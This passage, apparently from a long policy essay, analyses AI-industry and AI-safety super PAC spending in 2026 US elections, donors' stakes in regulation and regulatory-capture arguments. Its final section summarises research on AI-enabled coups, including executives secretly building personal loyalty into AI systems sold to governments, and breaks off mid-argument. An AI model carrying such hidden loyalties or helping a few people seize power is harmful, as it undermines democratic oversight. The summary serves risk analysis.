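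Brad Carson of Public First told the Associated Press that Lasher was "very good on AI issues too" and said, "We win either way," in a story carried by Newsday (2026). His network still spent between $13 million and $15 million on the race, depending on the count, to back one supporter of AI regulation against another. That was about half of its spending on federal elections in 2026.

### How far the safety groups went beyond offsetting

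At first, the safety groups' spending followed the attacks, which is consistent with the view that their money acts as a counterweight to the industry's. Leading the Future had already spent $1.1 million when Public First made its first purchase for Bores, worth $450,000, in February, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Chris Larsen, the crypto billionaire behind You Can Push Back, told the Associated Press that he got involved because of threats to make examples of candidates.

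The groups supporting Bores had outspent the group opposing him by early June, according to Transformer's tracker. *Why corporate AI super PACs spent $27 million on a local election* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the primary-day totals.

| | Against Bores | For Bores |
|---|---|---|
| February 19 | $1.1M | $0.45M (Public First only) |
| June 4 | $4.17M | $5.50M |
| June 23, primary day | $8.15M | $19.4M |

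The tracker runs a little behind the groups' own reports, so the June 4 figures are probably low. Even so, the groups helping Bores spent about three times as much in the final weeks as the group attacking him. By the end, they had spent $2.38 for every dollar it spent.

A donor who only wanted to cancel out the attacks would have stopped spending much earlier. She would have had little reason to outspend the attackers, because Coppock, Hill and Vavreck found that attack ads and supportive ads work about equally well, and Daniel Eth had expected Public First's money to have more effect per dollar than its opponent's.

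She has a better reply if she counts Michael Bloomberg's $10 million for Lasher, which brings the two sides close to even, at about $19 million for Bores and $18 million against him. But Lasher also wanted to regulate AI, and Bloomberg's money wasn't part of the industry's threat. Offsetting it may have been a reasonable way to help Bores win, but it had little to do with protecting legislators who regulate AI.

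All this spending also made it harder for anyone else to be heard. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that outside groups spent more than $40 million on the primary, the most of any House primary in 2026. About two-thirds of that was AI money. In informal interviews cited by Nguyen, The New Yorker found that people in the district were at least as interested in the cost of living, Israel and opposing Trump as in AI.

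### What the New York ads told voters

At least one of the early attack ads, about a "chaotic patchwork of state rules", addressed AI policy. Voters who saw it learned what the sponsors objected to and could decide whether they agreed.

The better-known attack ads were about immigration. Bores had worked for the data company Palantir, which had a contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations. In January, Think Big spent $326,000 on an ad alleging that he had made hundreds of thousands of dollars "building and selling the tech for ICE". According to City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026), Bores's time at the company overlapped with the ICE contract, but he said he never worked on it and had declined to include immigration work in a Justice Department contract that he did work on. He also said he left over Palantir's work for ICE,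 although the controversy about that work had begun well before he left.

Bores's lawyers wrote to Think Big and the television stations, calling the ad false and defamatory and demanding that they withdraw it. The lawyers complained that the group had bought the airtime late on a Friday so that stations couldn't pull the ad over the weekend. Think Big kept running it. Josh Vlasto, speaking for the group, accused Bores of hypocrisy and said that voters were entitled to know everything he had done at Palantir.

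Palantir is a fair subject for an attack ad in a Democratic primary, but the sponsors didn't seem to care about the issue. Joe Lonsdale, one of Leading the Future's donors, co-founded Palantir and supported Trump. Vlasto told City & State that Lonsdale's money had gone to the network's Republican arm and not to Think Big, but that would hardly reassure a voter who believed the ad came from opponents of deportation. The ads started an argument, but it wasn't about why venture capitalists opposed Bores.

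Ads for Bores also left out important facts. Names such as Jobs and Democracy, You Can Push Back and Dream NYC gave no indication of who had paid. Nguyen reports that *Politico* found at least eight new TikTok and Instagram accounts posting in support of Bores, and evidence linking them to You Can Push Back, which declined to comment. If the group ran the accounts, people had no way of knowing that a super PAC was behind what looked like ordinary enthusiasm from their neighbours.

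Voters learned most about the money from the other candidates. Lasher said in a debate that Bores talked about the company trying to defeat him but left out Anthropic and the crypto billionaire trying to elect him, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic had barred the use of its gifts in elections, so the charge fits its employees and its chief executive better than the company. Jack Schlossberg, another rival, said Bores was in the middle of "a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic". Bores answered that the fight was between people who wanted to regulate the powerful and people who didn't.

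Leading the Future made a similar charge in a statement quoted in The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*, complaining about five "dark-money super PACs" propping up Bores. The description fits Public First's super PAC, which got most of its money from its nonprofit, but not Dream NYC, whose filings named its donors.

### Dream NYC's closeness to the campaign

The names of Dream NYC's donors didn't show whether the group was independent of Bores. In February, within days of its first ads, it came under scrutiny over possible coordination with his campaign, according to Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem*.

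The close ties that worried a watchdog group aren't illegal in themselves, and no regulator has found that anyone broke the coordination rules. The FEC is short of commissioners, so the suspicion may never be confirmed or ruled out.

Dream NYC's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) lists a $500,000 gift in May from Daniel Ziegler, a researcher at Anthropic. That is about 143 times the $3,500 he could legally give Bores's campaign for the primary. If a group knows a campaign well enough to guess what it wants, a large gift to the group may be almost as useful to the candidate as a direct one.

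Dream NYC also depended on very few people. Ziegler had given $290,000 by the end of March, according to Transformer's tracker, and his May gift brought his total to $790,000, or 66 percent of the $1.2 million the group had raised by June 3. An OpenAI employee gave $200,000, and two people at the trading firm Jane Street gave $150,000 between them. Donations too small for the group to list by name came to $10 for the year. The effective number of donors was about 2.1, lower than Leading the Future's 3.0.

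Dream NYC published those names on June 11, twelve days before the vote, but by then it was already spending money that the report didn't cover. It had $104,000 left on June 3. In a notice filed on June 11, it reported spending a total of $1.67 million on the race, about $750,000 more than in the earlier report. Unless it was running up unpaid bills, it had received at least $600,000 since June 3, and it didn't have to name those donors until July.

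### Did the money let Bores speak freely?

Bores probably needed some help to compete, but he seems to have been able to present his views on AI policy without it. In February, about a week before Public First began spending on the race, he published an eight-point plan for federal AI law that would have made the RAISE Act's original requirements national. Dream NYC had only just started advertising, and the $19 million came months later.

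Transformer reported at the time that three-quarters of the donations to his campaign came from outside New York State, many of them from wealthy AI safety advocates. Those donations, and the expectation of more, may have made him braver. He may also have been willing to take the risk without them, since he had passed the RAISE Act before any of these groups spent money on him.

The two networks had more influence on what Bores talked about. According to Nguyen, his campaign said repeatedly that it had never planned to focus on AI safety, and Nguyen thinks the feuding super PACs pushed that label onto him. Bores then used it to his advantage, calling Leading the Future's spending "in its way, a credential" in *The Nation*. A candidate who wanted to talk mostly about housing or Trump would have found that harder once $27 million had made the race about AI.

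The spending was supposed to be mainly a warning to other politicians. Bores wrote that Democratic leaders had already told candidates in competitive races to avoid the subject of AI. If he was right, the threat had worked on those leaders before anyone voted, and Public First's promises hadn't reassured them. But he had an obvious interest in making the threat sound serious.

The primary did little to scare politicians away from regulating AI. Lasher won with 39 percent, and Bores finished second, a few thousand votes behind. In his victory speech, Lasher told the two big AI companies that he wouldn't be "taking my cues from either of you", and he promised to pursue much the same AI regulation as Bores. On the same day in Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator who had resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, won his race for the state senate. He had openly criticised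 AI super PACs during the campaign, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*.

It is unclear whether the attacks caused Bores to lose. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him close to winning. Calvin works for a group on Bores's side, and little-known candidates in crowded races often start in single digits. But Leading the Future didn't claim credit for the result, which is odd for a group that wanted to make an example of someone. Bores and Lasher were level in a poll a month before the vote, and both sides spent most of their money after that. Lasher also had Bloomberg's support and better connections in the city's Democratic establishment.

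If Bores had won, he would have entered Congress owing a great deal to a small group of donors. The super PACs helping him spent more than his own campaign did, and most of their money came from Larsen, a few AI researchers and Public First's unnamed donors. Carson objected to descriptions of the race as a fight between two billionaires and called it a contest between "two philosophical movements". He said that nongovernmental organisations, which he didn't name, had given his nonprofit $30 million before Anthropic gave anything. Bores was less exposed to donor influence than Flynn, because he already represented part of Manhattan and had a record that voters could judge, but he would still have found it difficult to oppose these donors and then raise money for a second term.

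### The November results

By the autumn, the largest AI network had become cautious. Shortly before the vote, Sledge found that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told him that the companies had underestimated how much people disliked data centres. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

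The three Republicans the network backed in contested races all lost. It spent the most on Darline Graham, who lost a Senate race in South Carolina despite $4.8 million in support. The network also backed Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat who won a fairly close House race in Florida by 5 points. Gage writes that the network lost every competitive general-election race it entered, which is true only if Moskowitz's race doesn't count as competitive.

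Public First's Democratic candidates did better than its Republican ones. By Gage's count, its four most prominent Democratic candidates for the House all won, including Scott Wiener in San Francisco and Manny Rutinel in Colorado. Four of its Republican House candidates lost, and its only notable Republican winner was Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska. The table lists some of the races in which either network spent money, using figures from Sataua and White.

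| Race | Candidate | Backer and spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Darline Graham (R) | Leading the Future, $4.8M | Lost, 46.7–51.1 |
| Montana 1st | Aaron Flint (R) | Leading the Future, $590,000 | Lost, 45.7–51.5 |
| North Carolina 1st | Laurie Buckhout (R) | Leading the Future, $509,000 in the primary | Lost, 46.8–50.1 |
| Florida 25th | Jared Moskowitz (D) | Leading the Future, $260,000 | Won, 51.5–46.4 |
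| Florida 25th | Scott Singer (R) | Public First, $857,000 | Lost, 46.4–51.5 |
| Alabama 2nd | Rhett Marques (R) | Public First, $960,000 in the primary | Lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Pete Ricketts (R) | Public First, about $270,000 in the primary | Won, 50.3–43.7 |
| Colorado 8th | Manny Rutinel (D) | Public First, $600,000 against his opponent | Won |

Every candidate targeted by the groups that campaign against AI-industry money lost. Tomorrow Together targeted six and Guardrails Alliance five. Both opposed Jon Husted in Ohio, so they targeted ten people in total. Nine were Republicans, and the tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles.

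Public First called the night a "crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, and Carson said, "We showed our might." Carson overstated his side's success, since the Republicans it backed did about as badly as those backed by Leading the Future. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

### Why win rates are poor evidence

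*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats took control of Congress and gained more than 40 House seats. In a year like that, a group's record depends mostly on which party it backed. Public First's network, for example, supported candidates from both parties for the same cause, and its Democrats won while its Republicans lost. If its ads had been decisive, party should have mattered less.

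The groups with perfect records had spent almost entirely against the losing party. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, found that groups sceptical of AI had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats. If each of the nine Republicans they targeted already had a 90 percent chance of losing, and the races were independent, the chance that all nine would lose without that spending is 0.9⁹, or 39 percent. In practice it would be higher, because a national swing moves every race in the same direction. Some of the nine surely had more than a 10 percent chance of winning, which lowers the figure, but it isn't much of a surprise that all nine lost in a Democratic year.

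A swing towards Democrats can't explain the defeat of Gomez, a Democrat. Guardrails Alliance may have made a difference, but this is one race, and incumbents lose for many reasons.

It is unclear whether the AI industry's support hurt or helped Graham in South Carolina. Annie Andrews, who beat her, called her "Data Center Darline" and used that support against her. But Republicans also lost the Senate race in Texas, where White lists only crypto money, and Trump had won both states comfortably. Graham might have lost even without the nickname, and the $4.8 million might have reduced her margin of defeat.

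Safe seats distort the record in the other direction, by making the spending look more effective. By early July, 25 of the 26 candidates whom Leading the Future had backed in completed primaries had won, CNBC reported, and Public First had won ten of its eleven races. A group that endorses 26 candidates who each have a 95 percent chance of winning should expect about 25 victories without buying any ads. Those endorsements may still be worth paying for, because a safe incumbent may be more willing to meet with a group that gave her money, even if she didn't need it to win.

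Even the losses are hard to count. Leading the Future spent money for Buckhout, and Public First for Marques, in primaries that both candidates won before losing in November. It isn't reasonable to credit Public First with Ricketts's victory either, because it spent about $270,000 to help him in his primary, while the crypto industry's Fairshake network spent $13.5 million against his opponent in the general election.

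### What the November money did for candidates and voters

The race between Moskowitz and Singer was the clearest contest between the two main networks in November. Leading the Future backed Moskowitz, the sitting Democrat, and Public First spent more than three times as much trying to replace him, which doesn't look much like defending a threatened legislator. Public First had good reason to support Republicans, since it wants both parties to take up the issue. But some of that support looks more like a reward. Among the first Republicans it backed was Marsha Blackburn, who had helped defeat the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025. Rewarding a politician for a vote may encourage others to vote the same way, but that is an attempt to influence them, which goes beyond protecting them from someone else's influence.

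Candidates spoke more freely about AI in November than in the spring, at least about data centres. Andrews attacked data centres in a conservative state and won. The most likely reason is that voters already felt strongly about the issue. In the worked example's terms, *v* had become large enough that a threat of attack ads no longer mattered much, and Leading the Future mostly stayed out of contested races anyway. Rich donors on the other side may have helped a little, but they deserve less credit for the change in public opinion, which had more to do with electricity bills than with the AI dangers that worry these donors.

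Ads in the Illinois primaries in March were no more open about AI than those in New York. Fortune (2026) reported that ads from the AI and crypto industries only occasionally alluded to either business. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group allied with the AI industry, was an exception. Its ad in Kansas openly promoted AI and warned that left-wing politicians would regulate it for their own benefit. The candidate it supported, Senator Roger Marshall, lost. Strategists may conclude that mentioning AI is a mistake, although many other Republicans also lost that year. Guardrails Alliance has more reason than the other networks to mention AI, because it can't make AI money unpopular without telling people where the money comes from.

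Rouhandeh reports that Graham had received more than three times as much from pro-AI groups as any other candidate in the country. Andrews could tell voters which industry was helping her opponent, but she couldn't name everyone who had paid for that help, because some of the money came from Building the Future, whose donors were still unnamed.

Leading the Future told reporters that it was committed to several election cycles and that "2028 will show who actually cares". Legislators who vote on AI bills before then will know that the network lost its most expensive race of the autumn, but also that Bores isn't in Congress.

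## What the donors stand to gain or lose from regulation

Most of the ads didn't mention AI, so voters had to guess what the donors behind them wanted. Supporters of Public First often say that light-regulation donors are protecting their profits, while safety donors are paying for rules that would reduce theirs. They are broadly right about the light-regulation donors, but right about only some of the safety donors. Whether new rules would reduce profits for Anthropic's shareholders depends heavily on which ones pass.

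### What each side owns

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz owns shares in OpenAI, Elon Musk's xAI and the French developer Mistral, and in many start-ups that build products on other companies' models. Venture capital firms mostly invest other people's money, and their partners typically keep a fifth or more of the profits. Andreessen Horowitz doesn't publish the value of its AI holdings.

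The Brockmans' wealth depends mostly on OpenAI. In May 2026, Greg Brockman testified in Musk's lawsuit against the company that his stake was worth nearly $30 billion. If a new law lowered OpenAI's value by a tenth of one percent, he would lose about $30 million on paper, which is more than he and his wife gave Leading the Future.

Dario Amodei's position at Anthropic is similar. The company first sold shares to the public on November 18, at $83 each, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion (Canelakes 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). Each of its seven founders holds about 240 million shares, according to the company's filing (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*), worth about $20 billion at the offering price. A 0.1% change in the share price therefore changes the value of Amodei's stake by $20 million, which is 20 times his gift to Public First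 PAC. Both men's donations are so small relative to their holdings that the amounts are very little help in judging whether they gave for financial gain or from conviction.

Some longtime AI safety donors also own part of Anthropic. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main funders of Coefficient Giving. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. Journalists reported in 2025 that he had moved the stake, then worth about $500 million, into a nonprofit vehicle to avoid a conflict of interest. Unless the nonprofit has sold the shares, they should be worth several times as much now. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Coefficient Giving, joined Anthropic in 2025 and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei.

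Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, led Anthropic's 2021 funding round and had earlier invested in DeepMind, now part of Google. He has said that he invests in AI companies partly so that they need less money from people who don't care about safety. There is no reliable public figure for what his Anthropic shares are worth. Federal law bars foreign citizens who aren't permanent US residents from giving to American campaigns, so his money has mattered mostly through research and advocacy groups. Sam Bankman-Fried's companies also put about $500 million into Anthropic in the spring of 2022, shortly before his super PAC campaigned for Carrick Flynn.

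Other safety donors have no obvious financial reason to want AI regulated. Michael Cohen is an academic researcher, and Chris Larsen and Jacob Eliosoff made their money in cryptocurrency. The claim that such donors aren't giving for profit is believable, but nobody can check it for the unnamed people who paid for most of Public First's election ads.

### The founders' pledge

Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their equity. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, values that commitment at $112 billion at the offering price. If they keep that promise, each founder would still have about 48 million shares, worth $4 billion.

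The pledge concerns shares, so its value changes with the market. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, valued the founders' combined holding at about $99 billion at the last private price, less than a month before the offering. The table shows the pledge's value then and after the offering.

| | Founders' combined stake | Pledged (80%) | Kept (20%) |
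|---|---|---|---|
| Last private price | $99B | $79B | $20B |
| Offering price, $83 | $139B | $112B | $28B |
| November 23, $87.64 | $147B | $118B | $29B |

The causes the founders intend to support gained nearly $40 billion, at least on paper, without anyone giving away a share. Those causes would lose money in the same way if regulation hurt the company. A rule that lowered the offering price by 10 percent would have cost the founders about $2.8 billion that they plan to keep and $11 billion that they plan to donate.

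How much the pledge reduces a founder's conflict of interest therefore depends on what she wants money for. If she mainly wants to spend it on herself, the pledge removes four-fifths of her reason to protect the share price. If she expects her donations to save lives or prevent a catastrophe, she may care more about the pledged shares than about the ones she keeps. Several of the founders have been interested in effective giving since long before they were rich, so the second description probably fits them better, which would make their motive for wanting Anthropic to succeed more admirable but just as strong.

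The founders can also revoke their pledges. In the prospectus, the company calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, Canelakes reports, and the founders haven't decided when they will give, how much at a time or to whom. They can't sell most of their shares for up to a year after the offering.

The founders could also give away their shares without giving up control of the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters put to stockholders but no right to profits. A company that the founders set up owns this share. A separate trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects a majority of the board. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders will still largely run Anthropic indefinitely, because they and the employees together can overrule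 the trust. A founder who had given away all her ordinary shares would still have an interest in Anthropic's power, though not in its profits.

Anthropic's share price affects how much its employees and the company itself can give, as well as its founders. About half of the staff have joined a programme in which they pledge shares to charity and the company adds up to three more for each one. Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares, 5 percent of the company, into a public benefit fund. On November 19, TechCrunch estimated that the fund, the employees' pledges and the company's matching shares were worth about $156 billion. Canelakes calculated that they lost $12 billion of that value within two trading days. Charities that hope for some of this money, including AI safety groups, now have their own reason to want Anthropic to do well.

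### How safety rules could profit a safety company

The economist George Stigler argued in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. They gain most when the rules keep competitors out. Regulation that comes to serve the firms it governs is called regulatory capture.

In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Marc Andreessen accused AI companies of supporting regulation for profit. He used a comparison from the economist Bruce Yandle, who had noticed that laws closing bars and liquor stores drew support from both Baptists, who believed drinking was wrong, and bootleggers, who sold more illegal alcohol when the legal sellers were shut. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from competitors.

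Applied to Anthropic, the argument is that warnings of an AI catastrophe lead legislators to require safety plans, audits and reports. Each costs a small company roughly as much as a big one, so it takes a much larger share of the small company's income. Some small companies give up and others never start, which leaves the big ones with less competition. Officials then turn to the big companies for help with the next set of rules, because those companies understand the technology best.

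Suppose that complying with a law costs $10 million a year. That would barely affect Anthropic, whose revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz, but a start-up with $20 million in annual revenue would have to spend half of it. The charge that regulation favours large companies in this way assumes that the start-up has to comply, and under the laws at the centre of this dispute it mostly doesn't.

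| | Who has to comply | Main duties | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost above $100 million | Safety plans, a way to shut models down, outside audits, liability for some disasters | Opposed the early version; later judged the benefits likely to outweigh the costs |
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with the full duties only for those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | Endorsed |
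| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Much the same companies as in California | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | Supported |

Training a model with 10²⁶ operations costs tens of millions of dollars or more in computing power, so an ordinary start-up never reaches the threshold. Under SB 53, even a company that trains such a model has lighter duties until its revenue passes $500 million. At that point a $10 million bill would be 2 percent of its revenue, a nuisance but unlikely to drive it out of business. The bipartisan draft that House Democrats rejected in June would likewise have required audits of four of the biggest developers. Lawmakers wrote these exemptions partly to answer the complaint about small firms, and the exemptions largely do so.

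The exemptions also weaken one of the other side's arguments. Andreessen Horowitz and its allies often say that they are defending "little tech", but the RAISE Act, which made its sponsor Alex Bores a target, would have imposed duties on OpenAI and on few of the firm's start-ups. Start-ups have a better complaint about state laws on the use of AI in areas such as hiring or health care, which can apply to ordinary businesses. The firm may also fear that a narrow law will be expanded. But neither concern explains why Leading the Future spent more on opposing Bores than on any other candidate.

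A more convincing version of the capture charge is that regulation would help Anthropic against its large rivals. Anthropic began publishing its own safety framework in 2023, so a law requiring one would add little to its costs and more to those of a competitor that has never written one. The company complains in its prospectus, quoted in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026), that regulators have used its disclosures to justify closer scrutiny of it than of "less transparent competitors". A law requiring the same disclosures from every company would remove that disadvantage.

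Anthropic's record on California's bills is consistent with this, since the company was more enthusiastic about the law that required less of it. Lansing points out that Anthropic opposed SB 1047 and endorsed the far weaker SB 53, and takes this as a sign that it wants to keep regulation in its own hands. But Lansing omits that after legislators accepted many of the changes Anthropic had asked for, Amodei wrote to the governor that the benefits of SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI still opposed the bill.

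The best evidence for the charge is that Anthropic has started to write rules itself. Politico reported in October that its representatives had been quietly promoting their own bill in Congress. Lansing describes a provision that would let the government block the release of a model if there was an imminent risk of it killing "more than 50 people". Such a power could stop a reckless rival, but it would also leave Anthropic free to release models whose dangers were smaller or less immediate. Companies routinely draft bills, and legislators can ignore them, but this is the kind of influence Stigler had in mind.

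### What Anthropic tells its investors

Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that it has argued, and expects to keep arguing, for rules that could raise its compliance costs, restrict its products or "otherwise slow our growth relative to competitors". A prospectus is useful evidence because a company can be sued for misleading the people who buy its shares. On its own, this disclosure supports the view that Anthropic is campaigning against its own financial interest.

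But companies list risks mainly to protect themselves if something goes wrong, and they have little reason to list the ways a policy might help them. Even so, regulation could reduce some of the risks on the same pages. Anthropic warns that any safety controversy, real or perceived, could seriously damage its business. It also warns that insurers might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). If a rival's model caused one, customers and governments would probably become more cautious about Anthropic's models too. Rules that make a disaster less likely therefore protect Anthropic's shareholders as well as everyone else.

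Other rules would hurt much more than a reporting requirement. Amodei has called for companies to slow the development of the most powerful systems together. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has committed to roughly $800 billion of computing power, which would be an alarming bill if it had to delay its products. He also thought Anthropic would not slow down on its own. But a month later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks while it improved security and alignment. No law required the delay, which had a real cost, but it was short and Anthropic had $131 billion in hand. An industry-wide slowdown would cost Anthropic more in sales, but would also help whichever company was ahead when it began.

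The effect of regulation on Anthropic's profits appears to depend on the type of rule. Existing transparency laws cost the company almost nothing and may help it against rivals. A binding limit on the pace of development would probably cost it a great deal, though its rivals would lose money too.

Anthropic also fears that its politics could lead to investigations, selective enforcement, lost government contracts and trouble with staff visas, according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). Some of this has already happened. In February, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The dispute shows that Anthropic will sometimes give up money for a principle, though it was not about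 AI safety laws.

### Scott Alexander's reply

In October, *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) called the regulatory capture story "clearly false". Alexander argues, among other things, that independent experts are as worried as people at AI companies. He cites a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics. More than half thought there was at least a 10 percent chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Several well-known researchers have also given up money or good jobs to warn people. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, risked about $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it.

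Alexander also shows that Amodei had these worries before he had a company to protect, so he is unlikely to have invented them to handicap competitors in 2026. Amodei took part in a long recorded debate about the danger of superintelligence in October 2013, when he didn't work in technology. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he hoped AI developers could be made to cooperate on safety instead of racing each other.

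These arguments are strong evidence that the fear of AI is sincere and that companies didn't invent it. They are much weaker evidence against the idea that a sincere company favours rules that suit it. Yandle's Baptists sincerely opposed alcohol, and the bootleggers still profited. Amodei's views in 2013 also can't show how 240 million shares affect his judgment now, particularly on details such as where to set a threshold or who should enforce a law. Those details determine who gains, and few outsiders follow them.

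Finally, Alexander argues that a plot of this kind would be "incredibly dumb". The prospectus partly supports him, since a company seeking favours from regulators would be unlikely to antagonise the administration that appoints them. But according to Lansing, Amodei also had a private dinner with Trump in September and discussed AI regulation with him. Relations with the administration could improve, and a law would stay in force after the president who signed it left office.

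Anthropic justifies its existence by arguing that powerful AI is coming anyway, so it is better for developers who care about safety to be among the leaders. If that is right, anything that makes Anthropic fall behind is bad for safety. A founder who believes this can sincerely oppose a costly rule on safety grounds. She may be both Baptist and bootlegger in Yandle's terms, and neither she nor anyone else can easily tell how much of her reasoning comes from concern for humanity and how much from concern for the company.

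### OpenAI's staff against their president

Donations from OpenAI's employees are a better test of motive than donations from Anthropic's. When Anthropic's staff gave to candidates who wanted AI regulated, the gifts fit both their convictions and their employer's position, so they can't show which mattered more. At OpenAI the two conflicted. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, found that the employees who donated most had given hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups supporting him, while Brockman was paying to defeat him.

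Those employees were helping a man their company's president considered a threat to the industry, and indirectly helping a cause their main competitor supported, which is hard to explain as self-interest. They weren't typical of OpenAI's staff, though, since many of the large donors seem to have worked on safety. They also gave up little money beyond their donations, because a single donation has very little chance of changing a law, and the law in question would have made little difference to the value of their shares.

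Their pressure inside the company had a clearer effect. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), an account based on internal messages, reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, showed staff a draft blog post on the company's AI policy views on June 1. By October 1, Brockman had told employees that he had no plans to give Leading the Future a second $25 million. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) quotes him as saying that the subject had become "so much of a distraction". Curi also attributes Brockman's decision partly to the revolt.

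Brockman never gave Leading the Future the second $25 million, and the group kept the first. He said only that he had no plans to give more, so he could still donate before 2028. The Brockmans gave a separate $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., President Trump's super PAC.

OpenAI's employees had power over Brockman that voters lack, because the company would struggle to replace them. They acted as a check on a rich donor without relying on another one, although they were unusually well paid themselves.

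### Sincerity, interest and legitimacy

Arguments about AI donors often treat three separate questions as one: whether a donor is sincere, whether she stands to gain, and whether either affects her right to spend so much on an election.

The two sides are hard to distinguish by sincerity. Amodei's fears are plainly genuine, but Andreessen has argued publicly for years that slowing AI would lead to deaths, and nothing suggests he doesn't believe it. Brockman's case is less clear. The Business Index's *OpenAI's Greg Brockman Wants AI Safeguards* (2026) contrasts his signature on an AI safety accord with his gift to a group that fights state AI rules, though he could consistently want federal safeguards and oppose state ones. Alexander repeats a former colleague's recollection that Brockman responded to a proposal for cooperation on safety by asking how OpenAI would win, but that is one person's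 memory of a 2017 meeting.

Financial interest is a better way to distinguish donors, but both networks include donors who have one. Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans, Amodei and the Anthropic employees who gave to Public First all own shares whose value could depend on the rules they are paying to influence. As far as anyone knows, Cohen and Eliosoff don't. The light-regulation donors' interest is easier to see, because fewer rules generally mean lower costs. Anthropic's shareholders would lose from some safety rules and gain from others, so their suggestions for wording a disclosure law deserve more suspicion than their calls for a strict limit on every company, including their own.

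Whether donors stand to gain or lose from regulation doesn't settle how much influence they should have. Suppose Amodei sold all his shares, gave the proceeds to a hospital and then sent Public First PAC another $1 million. Nobody could accuse him of protecting his company, but he would still have far more influence than a nurse at that hospital. Someone who objects to Brockman's $25 million only because he profits from OpenAI would have to accept the same sum from a billionaire who owns no shares in any company.

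A donor's financial interest still matters to anyone deciding how far to trust their advice. Hundreds of researchers with nothing to sell agree with Amodei that AI is dangerous, so his stake in his company is a poor reason to dismiss that belief. Any particular wording of a federal law has much less independent support, and his company's interest is strongest in that wording. A legislator could reasonably accept his warning and ask people who own no part of an AI company to help write the bill.

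## Whether safety donors weaken their own case against concentrated power

Many people who want Congress to regulate AI fear that the technology could let a few people, possibly those running an AI company, seize control of a country. Critics ask why anyone who fears this would use a large fortune to influence AI policy.

### The warning

In "AI-Enabled Coups" (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar start from the fact that nobody has ever seized power alone. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd and officials can quietly obstruct orders, so a plotter needs many people to cooperate. If AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials, the plotter would need far fewer people.

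The report describes three ways this could happen. A head of state could order that military AI systems be loyal to him personally. A company's executives could secretly build loyalty to themselves into systems that the government later buys. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them for hacking, weapons design and political strategy.

Later work pays more attention to money. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the effective altruism careers charity 80,000 Hours, describes a loop in which wealth buys political influence and influence protects wealth. AI could speed up this loop by moving income from workers to the owners of capital. A company could also run a personalized campaign to win over each member of Congress, offering money and superhuman help with re-election. The guide ranks the problem among the most pressing in the world but describes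 its size as very uncertain.

Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that she expects advanced AI to tighten the loop. Today, a billionaire who wants something done has to hire people, who may refuse, lack the right skills or get in each other's way. With advanced AI, he could pay for more computing power and run more copies of the same AI worker. She also said that if AI stopped improving now, she would expect only moderate concentration of power, within the historical range. Her warning is therefore mainly about future systems, and a super PAC in 2026 is at most an early and mild example.

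### The charge of inconsistency

Critics rarely set out the whole argument, but it seems to go like this:

1. It is dangerous for a few people to have far more control over AI than everyone else, even if they mean well.
2. Very large political donations give a few people that kind of control.
3. Safety donors make such donations and are likely to make larger ones.
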